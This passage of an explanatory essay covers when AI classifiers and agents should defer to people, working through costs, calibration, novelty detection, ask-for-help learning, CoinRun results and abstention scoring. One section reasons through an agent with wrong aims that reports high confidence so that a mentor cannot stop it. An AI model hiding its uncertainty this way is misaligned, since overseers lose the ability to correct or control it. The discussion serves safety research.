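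At the pharmacy's prices, holding a question for a reviewer with that 9.2% error rate costs about 14, so it lowers the expected cost only where the model's own error rate is above 14%. Passing on only the few groups of questions where the model often fails could improve the results, but passing every question to a person would make them worse.

### Too little confidence

A model can also score right answers too low, which causes needless waiting. Suppose the software scores 400 orders at 0.90 but is right on 99% of them. With a threshold of 0.95, it holds them all at a cost of 2,000, when acting on them would have cost 400. If it instead scores 400 orders at 0.99 but is right on only 90% of them, it acts on them all at a cost of 4,000, when holding them would have cost 2,000. At these prices, underconfidence loses 1,600, almost as much as the 2,000 lost to overconfidence.

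*ConfidenceBench* found that strong models were underconfident on questions whose answers they could not know. They stated 25% confidence, the test's equivalent of "I don't know", even on sets of questions where they guessed right far more than 25% of the time. The paper describes this as preferable to overconfidence in most uses, which is reasonable when errors do much more harm than waits. For urgent orders, where a wait can do more harm than an error, underconfidence would be the worse fault.

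Instructions to be careful can also cause underconfidence. Huang and colleagues told chat models to answer "I do not know" unless they were completely confident. This removed 5.6% of the confident errors but kept only 65.2% of the confident right answers. If both figures come from the same model, it withheld right answers at about six times the rate of wrong ones, which is worse than withholding answers at random. Asking models to review their answers had a similar effect, and one model kept only 1.9% of its right answers. Bonagiri and colleagues got much better results with instructions that let agents quit risky tasks, but those instructions listed specific reasons to quit and applied to a different kind of task.

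Some underconfidence appears only in the last step, when a model turns its estimate into a probability. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes forecasts by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. One question was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent multiplied the 1.1 million votes in the primary by 1.22, the usual ratio of general-election votes to primary votes, and got 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and put the chance at 25%, but more than 2 million people voted.

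In FutureSearch's view, the agent abandoned a correct conclusion. The agent's doubt had some basis, since its estimate was only 3% above the threshold and the actual ratio was over 1.8. But an unstable ratio could have been too low as easily as too high, so the instability was a reason to move towards 50%, not down to 25%.

The examples come from a review of the agent's 130 worst forecasts, so they don't show how common the problem is. In one of them, the agent was overconfident instead. It gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall, but the peso didn't fall.

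Recalibration can correct scores that are uniformly too low, but not scores that are too low on only some of the right answers. On yes-or-no questions, lowering the score of a right answer can also turn it into a confident error. The same agent correctly worked out how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution but gave adoption an 8% chance, and the Council then adopted one by that route. An 8% forecast for "yes" means 92% confidence in "no", so a system with a threshold of 0.90 would have acted on the wrong answer.

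## Deferring on inputs unlike the training data

A score that is low for ambiguous orders can still be high for unfamiliar ones, such as orders for a drug that came on the market after the developers trained the software.

### Why confidence can rise far from the data

Suppose software judges orders by dose alone and was trained only on orders between 6 and 14 mg. Half of the 10 mg training orders were faulty, and the share rose with the dose. The developers fit a standard curve in which the logarithm of the odds that an order is faulty equals the dose in mg minus 10.

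| Dose | Stated probability that the order is faulty | Within the training range? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 50% | Yes |
| 12 mg | 88% | Yes |
| 14 mg | 98.2% | Yes |
| 40 mg | Above 99.99999999% | No |

The normal dose of the new drug is 40 mg, but the software calculates that a 40 mg order has less than a one in ten trillion chance of being correct, and cancels it. The training orders determined the formula's slope between 6 and 14 mg, and the formula continues that slope beyond that range. Many neural networks compute functions made of straight pieces and extend the outermost piece in the same way, so their confidence also often grows as inputs get farther from the training data.

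No practical threshold would hold these orders, because the score measures only how close the second label is to the first. A novelty check would instead miss orders without a weight if such orders were common in training.

The hospital could add a filter that holds every order for a drug absent from the training data. At the usual costs of 5 for a wait and 100 for an error, holding 50 such orders a day costs 250. If the software would get half of them wrong, acting on them would cost much more, at 2,500. But if the new drug is just another brand of an old one, the software may be wrong on only 1% of the orders, so acting would cost 50 and the filter wastes 200. Holding the orders still lowers expected cost only if the error rate is above 5%, and the hospital has no labelled orders from which to estimate that rate.

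### Limiting the worst case

Jessica Taylor's conservative classifier deals with this by limiting the expected cost no matter which inputs cause the errors. Let P(x) be the probability of an input x in training, Q(x) its probability in use, and c(x) the average cost of acting on it. Nobody knows c(x) for individual inputs, but tests show that it averages at most 1 over the training distribution, which with the pharmacy's costs means an error rate of at most 1%. The system acts on x with probability a(x) and otherwise defers.

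The expected cost of its actions in use is the sum of Q(x)a(x)c(x) over all inputs. The derivation takes four steps.

1. Rewrite each term as [Q(x)a(x)/P(x)] × P(x)c(x).
2. The amounts P(x)c(x) add up to at most 1, so the whole sum can't exceed the largest value in the square brackets.
3. The sum reaches that value if all the cost falls on the input with the largest bracket.
4. To keep the worst case at or below a limit d, the bracket must therefore be at most d for every input. The system acts as often as this allows if

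a(x) = min(1, d × P(x)/Q(x)).

Suppose one kind of order makes up 0.1% of the training data and 1% of orders in use, so it is ten times as common in use. With d = 2, the system acts on it with probability 2/10, or 20%. In the worst case, this kind of order accounts for all of the average cost of 1 per order in training, so acting on it costs 1,000 each time. Always acting on it would then cost an average of 10 per order in use, while acting on it a fifth of the time costs an average of 2, which is the limit. If an input never occurs in training, P(x) is zero and the system always defers.

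The worst-case cost also includes the waits. Suppose orders for a recently introduced drug made up 2% of the training data but make up 20% of the orders the classifier handles after deployment.

| Policy | Share of the recent drug's orders acted on | Worst-case cost per order |
|---|---|---|
| Always act | 100% | 10.00 |
| Taylor's rule, d = 2 | 20% | 2.80 |
| Taylor's rule, d = 0.82 | 8% | 1.73 |
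| Hold the recent drug, act on the rest | 0% | 1.82 |
| Always wait | 0% | 5.00 |

The best limit here is about 0.82. Raising d by 1 adds 1 to the worst-case cost of acting, but the extra actions reduce the cost of waiting by only 0.1.

Taylor was uneasy that the system keeps some chance of acting on every input that had any probability in training, no matter how much more common that input has become. Taylor took this randomness as a sign of a flaw in the approach, although random choice makes sense against an adversary who can't predict it. In this example, the hospital could avoid it by holding every order for the recent drug, which raises the worst case by only 0.08.

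Timestamps cause a more awkward problem. Every order the system sees in use is dated later than all the training orders, so if the date is part of the input, every order looks new and the system defers on nearly all of them. The hospital can remove the date before comparing orders. But time sometimes matters, as the changing tastes in the MovieLens test showed, and the formula doesn't specify which details to ignore.

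The rule also requires a good forecast of the inputs the system will receive in use, and it assumes that the system's actions don't affect later inputs. If the recommended dose of an old drug changes, c(x) changes too, and the guarantee no longer applies even though the orders look the same.

### Guarantees without knowing the probabilities

In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) removed the need to know P and Q. "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning here unlike the training data. Their algorithm takes labelled training cases and a batch of unlabelled cases from use. They assume that some rule in a known family labels every case correctly, both in training and in use.

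Many rules in the family may fit the training data but disagree on new cases. For any set of cases to defer, the algorithm finds the fitting rule under which the classifier's remaining decisions would be most costly. It then chooses the set with the lowest worst-case cost, including the cost of deferring.

El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy was stricter because it deferred on every case where the rules that fit the training data disagreed. Kalai and Kanade note that it can defer on everything, even when the inputs are still like the training data. Only one of the fitting rules is true, so Kalai and Kanade's algorithm counts the errors that a single rule could reveal rather than every disagreement.

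If an error costs 1, the expected cost per case is at most

(w/L) × D + 2v log₂(3n)/n.

Here D is the distance between the training and use distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. There are n training cases and n cases from use. The VC dimension, v, measures the complexity of the family of rules as the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way.

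Suppose D is 0.1 and v is 10, which is the value of v for a straight boundary that uses nine facts about each order. At the pharmacy's prices, the bound is about 6.0 per order with 5,000 labelled orders, 3.5 with 10,000 and 0.9 with 100,000. Always waiting costs 5 per order, so the guarantee is useless with only 5,000 labelled orders, though the algorithm might still do well in practice.

A sharper version of the bound replaces D with the share of inputs on which Taylor's rule would defer, but has a larger second term. Kalai and Kanade built on a 2020 algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues, which separately limited errors on the new inputs and deferrals on inputs like the old ones. The 2020 algorithm's bounds shrink roughly with √(v/n) instead of v/n. For v = 10 and n = 10,000, ignoring logarithms and constants, these values are 3.2% and 0.1%. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that guarantees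 of this kind require the unlabelled cases from use.

Neither algorithm needs a measure of similarity between orders, because the family of rules determines what the old cases imply about the new ones. The guarantee fails if the true rule lies outside the family. It also fails for ambiguous orders, because no rule can always label an order correctly when the child's weight is missing.

### When some errors are permanent

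The discussion so far assumes a fixed classifier. An agent could instead learn during use which unfamiliar inputs it can handle. Most learning algorithms do this by trying each action and observing the result.

The "Heaven or Hell" problem shows how this fails when an error is permanent. An agent must choose between two actions that look alike. One gives a reward of 1 at every later step, the other gives 0 forever, and the agent can't go back. The agent learns which is which only after choosing, so if the two actions are equally likely to be the good one, no strategy has an expected total reward above 500 over 1,000 steps.

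*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the agent a mentor who shows it what to do when asked. The agent's goal is to avoid catastrophe at every step, so a low average error rate is not enough. If it has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, it has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

Access to a mentor is provably not enough to prevent catastrophe. In general, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Such an agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known family that is simple enough to learn.

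Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that must also earn rewards in an environment that never resets. At each step:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the most similar stored situation in which the mentor chose that action.
3. If that situation is close enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, copies the answer and stores it.

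This relies on local generalization, the assumption that copying the mentor's action from one situation to another changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two situations. If the multiple were 0.1 percentage points per kilogram of body weight, copying a decision from a patient 2 kg lighter would add at most 0.2 percentage points of risk.

The agent doesn't need the multiple, but it must measure the distance to the nearest stored situation exactly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. Local generalization fails if risk jumps between similar cases. Plaut and colleagues give the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray. If the cancer risk rises abruptly at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone would treat two very different cases as nearly the same. They respond that a better description would place the cases far apart, but someone has to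 find that description or a detector that behaves as if it had one. Without local generalization, no algorithm can be guaranteed to avoid catastrophe while asking few questions, even if the mentor's policy is simple.

With these assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help approaches zero. This convergence can be very slow. With n features and T steps, the number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps with one feature, but about 530,000 with ten, so a pharmacist would still be answering questions on about half the orders. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible, but Plaut does not intend the algorithm for practical use.

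### Acting only within a safe region

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent that has no mentor to ask and can only act or abstain. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Abstaining earns 0, and the agent doesn't find out what acting would have earned.

Liaw and Plaut represent a completely familiar input as a point and measure how unfamiliar other inputs are by their distance from it. Acting on the familiar input has a positive reward. They assume that the reward for acting changes by at most a fixed amount, S, per unit of distance, so acting on an input at distance r can lose at most S × r. Very large losses are therefore possible only on very unfamiliar inputs.

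For a planned number of decisions T, their rule works as follows:

- If the input is more than about ln T from the familiar point, abstain.
- Divide the region inside that distance into small cells. If past rewards in a cell are so low that acting there must be harmful on average, even after allowing for noise and variation within the cell, abstain there from then on.
- Otherwise, act and record the reward.

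The radius is 6.9 for 1,000 decisions and 13.8 for a million. It grows with the number of decisions because a single loss affects the average less when there are more of them. If S is 1, the worst action within the larger radius loses about 14, which hardly changes the average over a million decisions.

Two further theorems show why the rule needs both the boundary and the exploration inside it. If inputs are sometimes so extreme that their average distance is infinite, an agent that always acts on its first input can have an infinite expected loss. If every input is far away, the agent can't learn whether acting is good or disastrous without risking disaster, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

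For independent inputs from one fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut proved that the average shortfall from the best possible policy approaches zero, but their bound shrinks slowly. Even with one feature, and ignoring constants, it takes more than 20 million decisions for the bound's main term to fall below the most an agent could lose by never acting. In Liaw and Plaut's simulations of up to 500,000 decisions, the rule limited the losses from extreme inputs that made a standard exploring algorithm fail.

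The agent must be able to measure its distance from the familiar point, and it must know S and the noise level. Abstaining must also be harmless, which it isn't for an urgent insulin order. If the reward drops suddenly inside the region, a single action there can cause a loss of any size. If conditions change, the agent may keep abstaining in a cell that has become safe.

### Agents that assume the worst

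A pessimistic agent can detect unfamiliar situations without measuring distance. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, michaelcohen (2020) describes one designed with Marcus Hutter. The agent keeps many models of how the world works and gives each a probability based on past observations. To evaluate a plan, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, then uses the lowest reward any of them predicts.

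Suppose three models have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and predict rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 for the agent's best plan. With β = 0.8, the agent considers the first two models and values the plan at 0.7. With β = 0.95, it considers all three and values it at 0.1. If it expects the mentor to earn 0.6, it acts in the first case and will usually defer in the second. (The full design adds some randomness to this comparison.)

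After the agent has seen many similar situations, the probable models tend to make similar predictions, so pessimism makes little difference. In a new situation their predictions may differ widely, which lowers the value the agent assigns to its plan and makes it defer. This approach needs no distance measure, but it requires the true description of the world to be among the agent's models. If it isn't, a dangerous plan may score well under every model.

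The agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and its chance of asking approaches zero. Developers can also set β so that, with high probability, the agent will never be the first to cause a given event below a chosen level of complexity. They need to know roughly how complex the event is, but they don't need to define it.

michaelcohen doubts that anyone could run this agent, because it would have to consider too many models. Its usefulness is also uncertain, since a β high enough for confidence in its safety might stop it from doing much better than its mentor. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah adds that such an agent might end up always deferring. The agent by Plaut and colleagues avoids the calculation over models, but depends on a good measure of similarity.

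In *Learning to be Cautious* (2025), Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues treat caution as something to be learned.

### Novelty detectors in a video game

The theorems assume that an agent can recognize unfamiliar situations. Researchers tested how well existing methods do this in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player jumps over obstacles to reach a coin.

During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. It could still jump gaps and avoid enemies, but it had learned to reach the wall instead of the coin, because nothing in its training distinguished the two goals.

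Czempin and colleagues (2026) allowed the agent to ask for help at any step, after which a mentor played the rest of the level. They compared several ways of deciding when to ask, and Plaut reports the results:

| Method | When the agent asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | Its most probable action has a low probability | Among the two best |
| Heuristic | At random, with the same small probability at every step | Among the two best |
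| Ensemble | An uncertainty signal from several models is high | No better than random |
| SVDD | The input looks unlike the training data | No better than random |

The random baseline decides only once, at the start of each level, whether to ask for help. The heuristic also decides at random, but it does so at every step, so it is more likely to ask on long levels. With a 1% chance per step, the probability that the agent has asked is 39% by step 50 and 95% by step 300. An agent that soon finds the coin therefore usually finishes alone, while one that is stuck at the wall eventually gets help.

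This works only because going to the wall does no harm. If the wrong goal were dangerous, the agent would often ask too late. Plaut calls all the methods moderately successful at best and suggests making the wrong goal fatal in a future test.

One likely reason the detectors failed is that a small yellow coin in a new place barely changes the image. An earlier study, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), offers another explanation for detectors that use the agent's internal state. It found that these detectors asked for help only after the agent had made mistakes, and further analysis suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all. The agent could ignore the coin during training because reaching the wall was enough.

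The pharmacy software could have the same weakness. If every training order was for a tablet, the software may learn to ignore the field that states how to give the drug. A detector that examines only the software's internal features would then miss the first order for an injection. The hospital should also compare each order's original fields with those in the training orders, though CoinRun suggests even this can miss a small but important change.

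Better training data is sometimes a simpler remedy than deferring. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained on levels with the coin anywhere in the last 20% learned to collect it anywhere in the level. But developers can vary the coin's position in training only if they realize that it might change later.

### Comparing right and wrong cases

A hospital ultimately wants to detect errors, and many unfamiliar orders are easy to label. Heng and Soh (2026), in *Know When to Abstain*, therefore rank inputs by a different ratio from Taylor's:

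how common such inputs are among correctly labelled cases ÷ how common they are among wrongly labelled cases.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, shows that among all rules that keep a given share of the right decisions, this ranking lets through the fewest wrong ones. The true ratio is unknown, so Heng and Soh estimate it. One of their scores, Δ-KNN, compares an input's distance from the nearest training cases that the classifier got right with its distance from the nearest ones it got wrong. They also combine this score with RLog, the gap between the classifier's two highest raw outputs.

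They tested image classifiers on a mixture of ordinary photographs and altered versions, such as sketches and damaged pictures. They also tested a language model on product reviews. In both cases, the inputs changed but the meaning of the labels did not. In the results below, a score of 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 means a ranking as bad as random deferral. The image scores are averages over seven test sets for one model, CLIP.

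| Score | Images | Reviews under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.387 | 0.401 |
| Distance from the nearest training cases | 0.474 | 0.711 |
| Δ-KNN | 0.225 | 0.412 |
| RLog | 0.200 | 0.410 |
| Δ-KNN and RLog combined | 0.163 | 0.394 |

Distance from the training data alone did worse than the ordinary confidence score on both the image and review tasks. Comparing cases the classifier got right with cases it got wrong cut the image figure by more than half. On reviews, this comparison did much better than distance alone, but even the combined score was only slightly better than the classifier's highest probability.

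These scores don't replace a novelty filter. Δ-KNN depends only on the ratio of the two distances. An order 2 units from the nearest right cases and 6 from the nearest wrong ones gets the same score as an order at distances of 20 and 60, although the second is far from everything in training. RLog can also rise with distance, as in the 40 mg example. A hospital could first hold orders far from all its training cases, then rank the rest by the combined score. It would need held-out orders from recent use to check whether the first step is worthwhile.

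### When an agent has a reason not to ask

Unlike the pharmacy software, an agent that pursues its own aims might have a reason to hide its uncertainty, because asking for help gives a person the chance to stop it. Plaut accepts that an agent with the wrong aims would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking.

Plaut replies that asking for help is meant to be part of training, which may continue during use, not a way to catch a badly trained agent later. The aim is to build an agent that benefits from asking because it is uncertain about its own objective.

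Suppose an agent thinks two objectives are equally likely. An action is worth 10 points under one and −20 under the other, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking reveals the true objective but subtracts 1 point. The agent has good reason to ask, because asking is worth 4 points on average, while acting at once is worth −5. Half the time, asking tells the agent that it should act and it gains 10, which averages to 5 points before subtracting the 1 for asking.

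Now suppose the agent is certain that the first objective is its own, and expects the mentor to block the action. Acting is worth 10 to it and asking is worth −1, so it gains by reporting high confidence instead of asking. Plaut's reply therefore depends on training that keeps the agent uncertain about its objective. Training can easily produce a wrong goal unintentionally, as it did with the CoinRun agent.

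A separate program that compares inputs with the training data could send unfamiliar cases to a person regardless of the confidence the agent reports, so it doesn't rely on the agent's honesty. But it would miss an agent that misbehaves on familiar inputs, and the CoinRun detectors show that it could also miss small changes that matter.

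## Setting the threshold and training a system to defer

A hospital with a score that ranks its orders reasonably well must still choose the threshold below which the software holds an order. It can calculate the threshold from the costs of errors and waits, or try several on held-out orders and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

The first method needs calibrated scores. The second needs only a good ranking, but the held-out orders have to resemble future ones.

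### Sorting IT tickets

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) gives figures for both methods. The data were 47,837 IT help desk tickets in eight categories, such as hardware and purchases. Sending a ticket to the right team cost 0, passing it to a person cost 1, and sending it to the wrong team cost 5. The break-even error rate is therefore 20%, which gives a calculated threshold of 0.80.

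Gupta trained a simple statistical model on the words in each ticket, then tried five thresholds on 4,784 tickets kept for that purpose. The cheapest was 0.60. These are the results on 9,567 other tickets:

| Threshold | Tickets acted on | Right, among those | Cost per 1,000 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always act) | 100% | 84.7% | 763 |
| 0.50 | 81.0% | 92.1% | 510 |
| 0.60 (chosen) | 70.5% | 95.0% | 472 |
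| 0.70 | 60.1% | 96.8% | 494 |
| 0.80 (calculated) | 48.7% | 98.2% | 556 |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 99.4% | 673 |
| Always wait | 0% | none acted on | 1,000 |

The chosen threshold cut the cost by 38%, and the calculated one by 27%. They differ because the classifier was underconfident. The table implies that tickets scored between 0.60 and 0.70 had the right label about 85% of the time, so acting on them was worthwhile, but a threshold of 0.80 defers them all. Tickets scored between 0.50 and 0.60 had the right label only about 73% of the time, which is below the required 80%. Recalibrating the score first would probably have brought the two methods' results close together.

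Three other trained classifiers gave similar savings:

| Classifier | Chosen threshold | Cost per 1,000, always acting | Cost per 1,000, with threshold | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based statistical model | 0.60 | 763 | 472 | 38.1% |
| Support vector machine | 0.70 | 687 | 434 | 36.7% |
| Random forest | 0.60 | 910 | 571 | 37.3% |
| DistilBERT, a small neural network | 0.90 | 615 | 396 | 35.5% |

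The best thresholds for the four classifiers ranged from 0.60 to 0.90, even though the prices were the same for all of them. A help desk that replaces its classifier should therefore choose the threshold again.

When Gupta tried 99 thresholds instead of five, the choice for the word-based model moved from 0.60 to 0.65, and its cost per 1,000 new tickets rose from 472 to 482. Costs near the minimum differ so little that a fine search partly fits chance variation in the held-out data. For the same reason, a hospital should measure the final cost on orders it didn't use to choose the threshold. The 0.60 threshold cost 461 per 1,000 on the tickets Gupta used to choose it, compared with 472 on new ones.

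Gupta also varied the costs of waiting and of errors. The chosen policy beat both always acting and always waiting in 14 of the 16 combinations. The exceptions were the two where waiting cost at least three quarters as much as an error.

Prompted language models were much less accurate. Gupta tested four, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, giving each the category names either alone or with 24 example tickets. The best of these eight conditions classified 47.7% of 1,000 tickets correctly, compared with 87.9% for DistilBERT on the same tickets. Gupta then recalibrated each model's stated confidence on 500 tickets and applied the break-even rule. The rule deferred every ticket in seven conditions, and in the eighth it acted on 19, all correctly.

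GPT-4o-mini with examples gave a confidence of 1.0 for every ticket. Recalibration changed this to 0.48 for every ticket, which is better calibrated but still can't separate good answers from bad. Deferring everything was still the right decision, since it cost 1,000 per 1,000 tickets, while acting on everything would have cost at least 2,600. Trying thresholds on held-out tickets would hardly have helped, because no threshold left a useful number of tickets with an error rate below 20%.

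These were small models, and Gupta never told them what the categories meant, while the trained classifiers had learned from 33,486 labelled tickets. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what language models can do with better instructions. The costs are also correct only if people always route deferred tickets correctly. If they sent 5% to the wrong team, each deferral would cost 1.25, and the break-even error rate would rise to 25%.

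### A threshold with a guarantee

Some hospitals would rather have a limit on the error rate than the lowest expected cost. A threshold that met the limit on last month's orders may have done so by luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a method that allows for luck. For the pharmacy, it works as follows:

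1. Choose a target error rate, say 5%, and an acceptable chance of missing it, also 5%.
2. List the candidate thresholds before looking at any labels. With five candidates, each gets a fifth of the acceptable chance, or 1%.
3. Run the finished software on held-out orders. For each threshold, count the orders it would accept and the errors among them.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound, the highest true error rate that is still reasonably consistent with that count.
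5. Use the lowest threshold whose bound is within the target. If there is none, report that the target is unattainable.

Two formulas for the bound are common. The Hoeffding bound adds √(ln(1/γ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate, where n is the number of accepted orders and γ is the 1% from step 2. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the true error rate at which the observed number of errors or fewer would have only a 1% chance of occurring. It takes a computer to calculate, but it is usually tighter.

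Here are both for 5,000 imaginary held-out orders:

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed rate | Hoeffding bound | Clopper–Pearson bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5,000 | 300 | 6.0% | 8.1% | 6.8% |
| 0.70 | 4,500 | 207 | 4.6% | 6.9% | 5.4% |
| 0.80 | 4,000 | 140 | 3.5% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| 0.90 | 3,000 | 60 | 2.0% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 22 | 1.1% | 4.5% | 1.8% |

A manager who looked only at observed rates would pick a threshold of 0.70. But if the true rate at that threshold were 5.2%, a sample of this size would still show 4.6% or less about 4% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson bound gives a threshold of 0.80, and the Hoeffding bound gives 0.90, which holds another 1,000 orders.

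The guaranteed threshold isn't necessarily the cheapest, because the method accepts as many orders as the error target allows. At the pharmacy's prices, a threshold of 0.80 costs 19,000 and one of 0.90 costs 16,000. Holding the 1,000 orders between them is cheaper because the classifier's error rate on those orders is 8%. A hospital that knows its prices can use the guarantee as an upper limit on errors, then raise the threshold if that lowers the cost.

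Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven open language models. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, got 21.2% of a set of common-sense questions wrong. With a 5% error target and the Clopper–Pearson bound, it answered 57% of the questions and got 4.3% of those wrong. With the Hoeffding bound, the method found no acceptable threshold in 89 of 100 random splits of the same data.

The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure produces a bad threshold, and a result of "unattainable" counts as a success. Among the runs that do find a threshold, the share of bad ones can exceed that limit. With the same 5% target, the procedure found a threshold for Vicuna-13B in only 14 of 100 splits, and the model's error rate in those splits averaged 5.5%. When a target is nearly out of reach, thresholds often pass by luck, so the hospital should be wary of one that passes only after several attempts with new data.

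In their experiments, Dong and Shinnou also tried every score in the held-out data as a threshold, without dividing the acceptable chance among them. They acknowledge that the strict proof applies most clearly to a list of thresholds fixed in advance.

### Errors among accepted cases and errors overall

A vendor may promise an error rate of at most 3% and mean 3% of all orders. If the software holds 900 of 1,000 orders and gets 30 of the other 100 wrong, the vendor has kept that promise, but the software is wrong on 30% of the orders it acts on. Holding more orders can always lower the overall rate, whatever the quality of the score.

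In conformal prediction, it is easy to confuse the error rate over all cases with the error rate over the cases the software acts on. This method gives each case a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set includes the right one. With two labels, the software can act when the set contains one label and defer when it contains both or neither. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that a set with both labels is never wrong, so the errors fall on the remaining cases. Suppose the guarantee is 95% and 600 of 1,000 orders get both labels, while none get an empty set. The 50 expected errors then all fall on the 400 orders the software acts on, so its error rate on those orders is 12.5%. The researchers also found that several earlier papers had calculated this rate incorrectly.

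A guarantee on either rate no longer holds when new orders stop resembling the held-out ones, which can happen after a new drug, a redesigned form or a change in who writes the orders. Any change to the software can also void the guarantee, including a vendor's unannounced update to a language model. Because the guarantee is an average over all accepted orders, it can hold for the hospital as a whole while the software is wrong on a fifth of the orders for dialysis patients.

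### Why rare errors need so many cases

Suppose the software accepts n held-out orders and makes no errors. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 3/n.

| Accepted orders with no errors | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
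| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Certifying an error rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 accepted orders with no errors. If the software accepts 80% of orders, the hospital has to start with 37,500. One error raises the requirement to about 47,000 accepted orders. With the Hoeffding bound, an error-free test would need about 150 million accepted orders, so that formula is impractical for rare errors.

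Software that barely meets the standard will usually fail the test. If its true error rate is 1 in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of processing 30,000 orders without an error. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. The labels must also be extremely accurate, because a reviewer who misjudges one order in a thousand would report about 30 errors that never happened.

This is a problem for the decisions where errors do the most harm. In the earlier example with L = 10,000 and w = 5, the break-even rate was 0.05%, so it takes 6,000 error-free orders to establish that acting is worthwhile. A hospital with fewer orders can require a separate check, such as a maximum dose, or keep sending those orders to a pharmacist.

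### Scoring that rewards "I don't know"

So far, the hospital has added a threshold to finished software. Developers can also train a model to abstain by itself, but many of the tests they use to compare models discourage it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that accuracy counts an abstention as a failure, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

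Ranking models by accuracy can favor guessing over abstaining. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40, so its accuracy is 60%. The second guesses on those 40 and gets 4 right and 36 wrong, so its accuracy is 64% and it ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues found a real case of this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

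They propose telling the model the scoring rule along with the question. For a confidence threshold t, the scores are

- right answer: 1
- abstention: 0
- wrong answer: −t/(1 − t).

If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is above t. A wrong answer loses 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when t is 0.75 and 9 points when t is 0.9. When t is 0, wrong answers lose nothing, and the rule simply measures accuracy. The pharmacy's break-even rate of 5% corresponds to a t of 0.95 and a penalty of 19 points.

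In the example above, a penalty of 1 gives the guessing model 28 points and the careful one 60. But such penalties are rare. An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) listed ten influential benchmarks, nine of which gave no credit for "I don't know".

To test the proposal, Kalai and colleagues used four models that were at the frontier in late 2025. They also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. GPT-5's average scores were as follows:

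| | Answers once | Abstains if inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scoring rule not stated | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Score with a penalty of 1, rule not stated | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Score with a penalty of 1, rule stated | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The first row shows why a developer who is judged on accuracy might reject the method, even though it greatly improves the score once errors are penalized. Stating the rule also helped, but with high stated penalties (3 and 9), all four models still scored below zero when they answered once, so they would have done better by never answering.

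Kalai and colleagues also report that with the rule stated, their method no longer lowers accuracy. This result is less impressive than it sounds because they used a different method when there was no penalty, having the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. They concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in ordinary questions, so a model that responds well to stated penalties may still guess when users don't mention one.

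Developers can use the same kind of score as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and training makes the ones that earn higher rewards more likely. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" could significantly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

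### Can a model learn when to abstain?

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of training on Qwen3-14B, an open model. The first used reinforcement learning to teach the model to answer or abstain, with a reward based on the threshold in the question. The second left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to predict whether each of the model's answers was right. The system showed an answer only if the predicted probability was above t.

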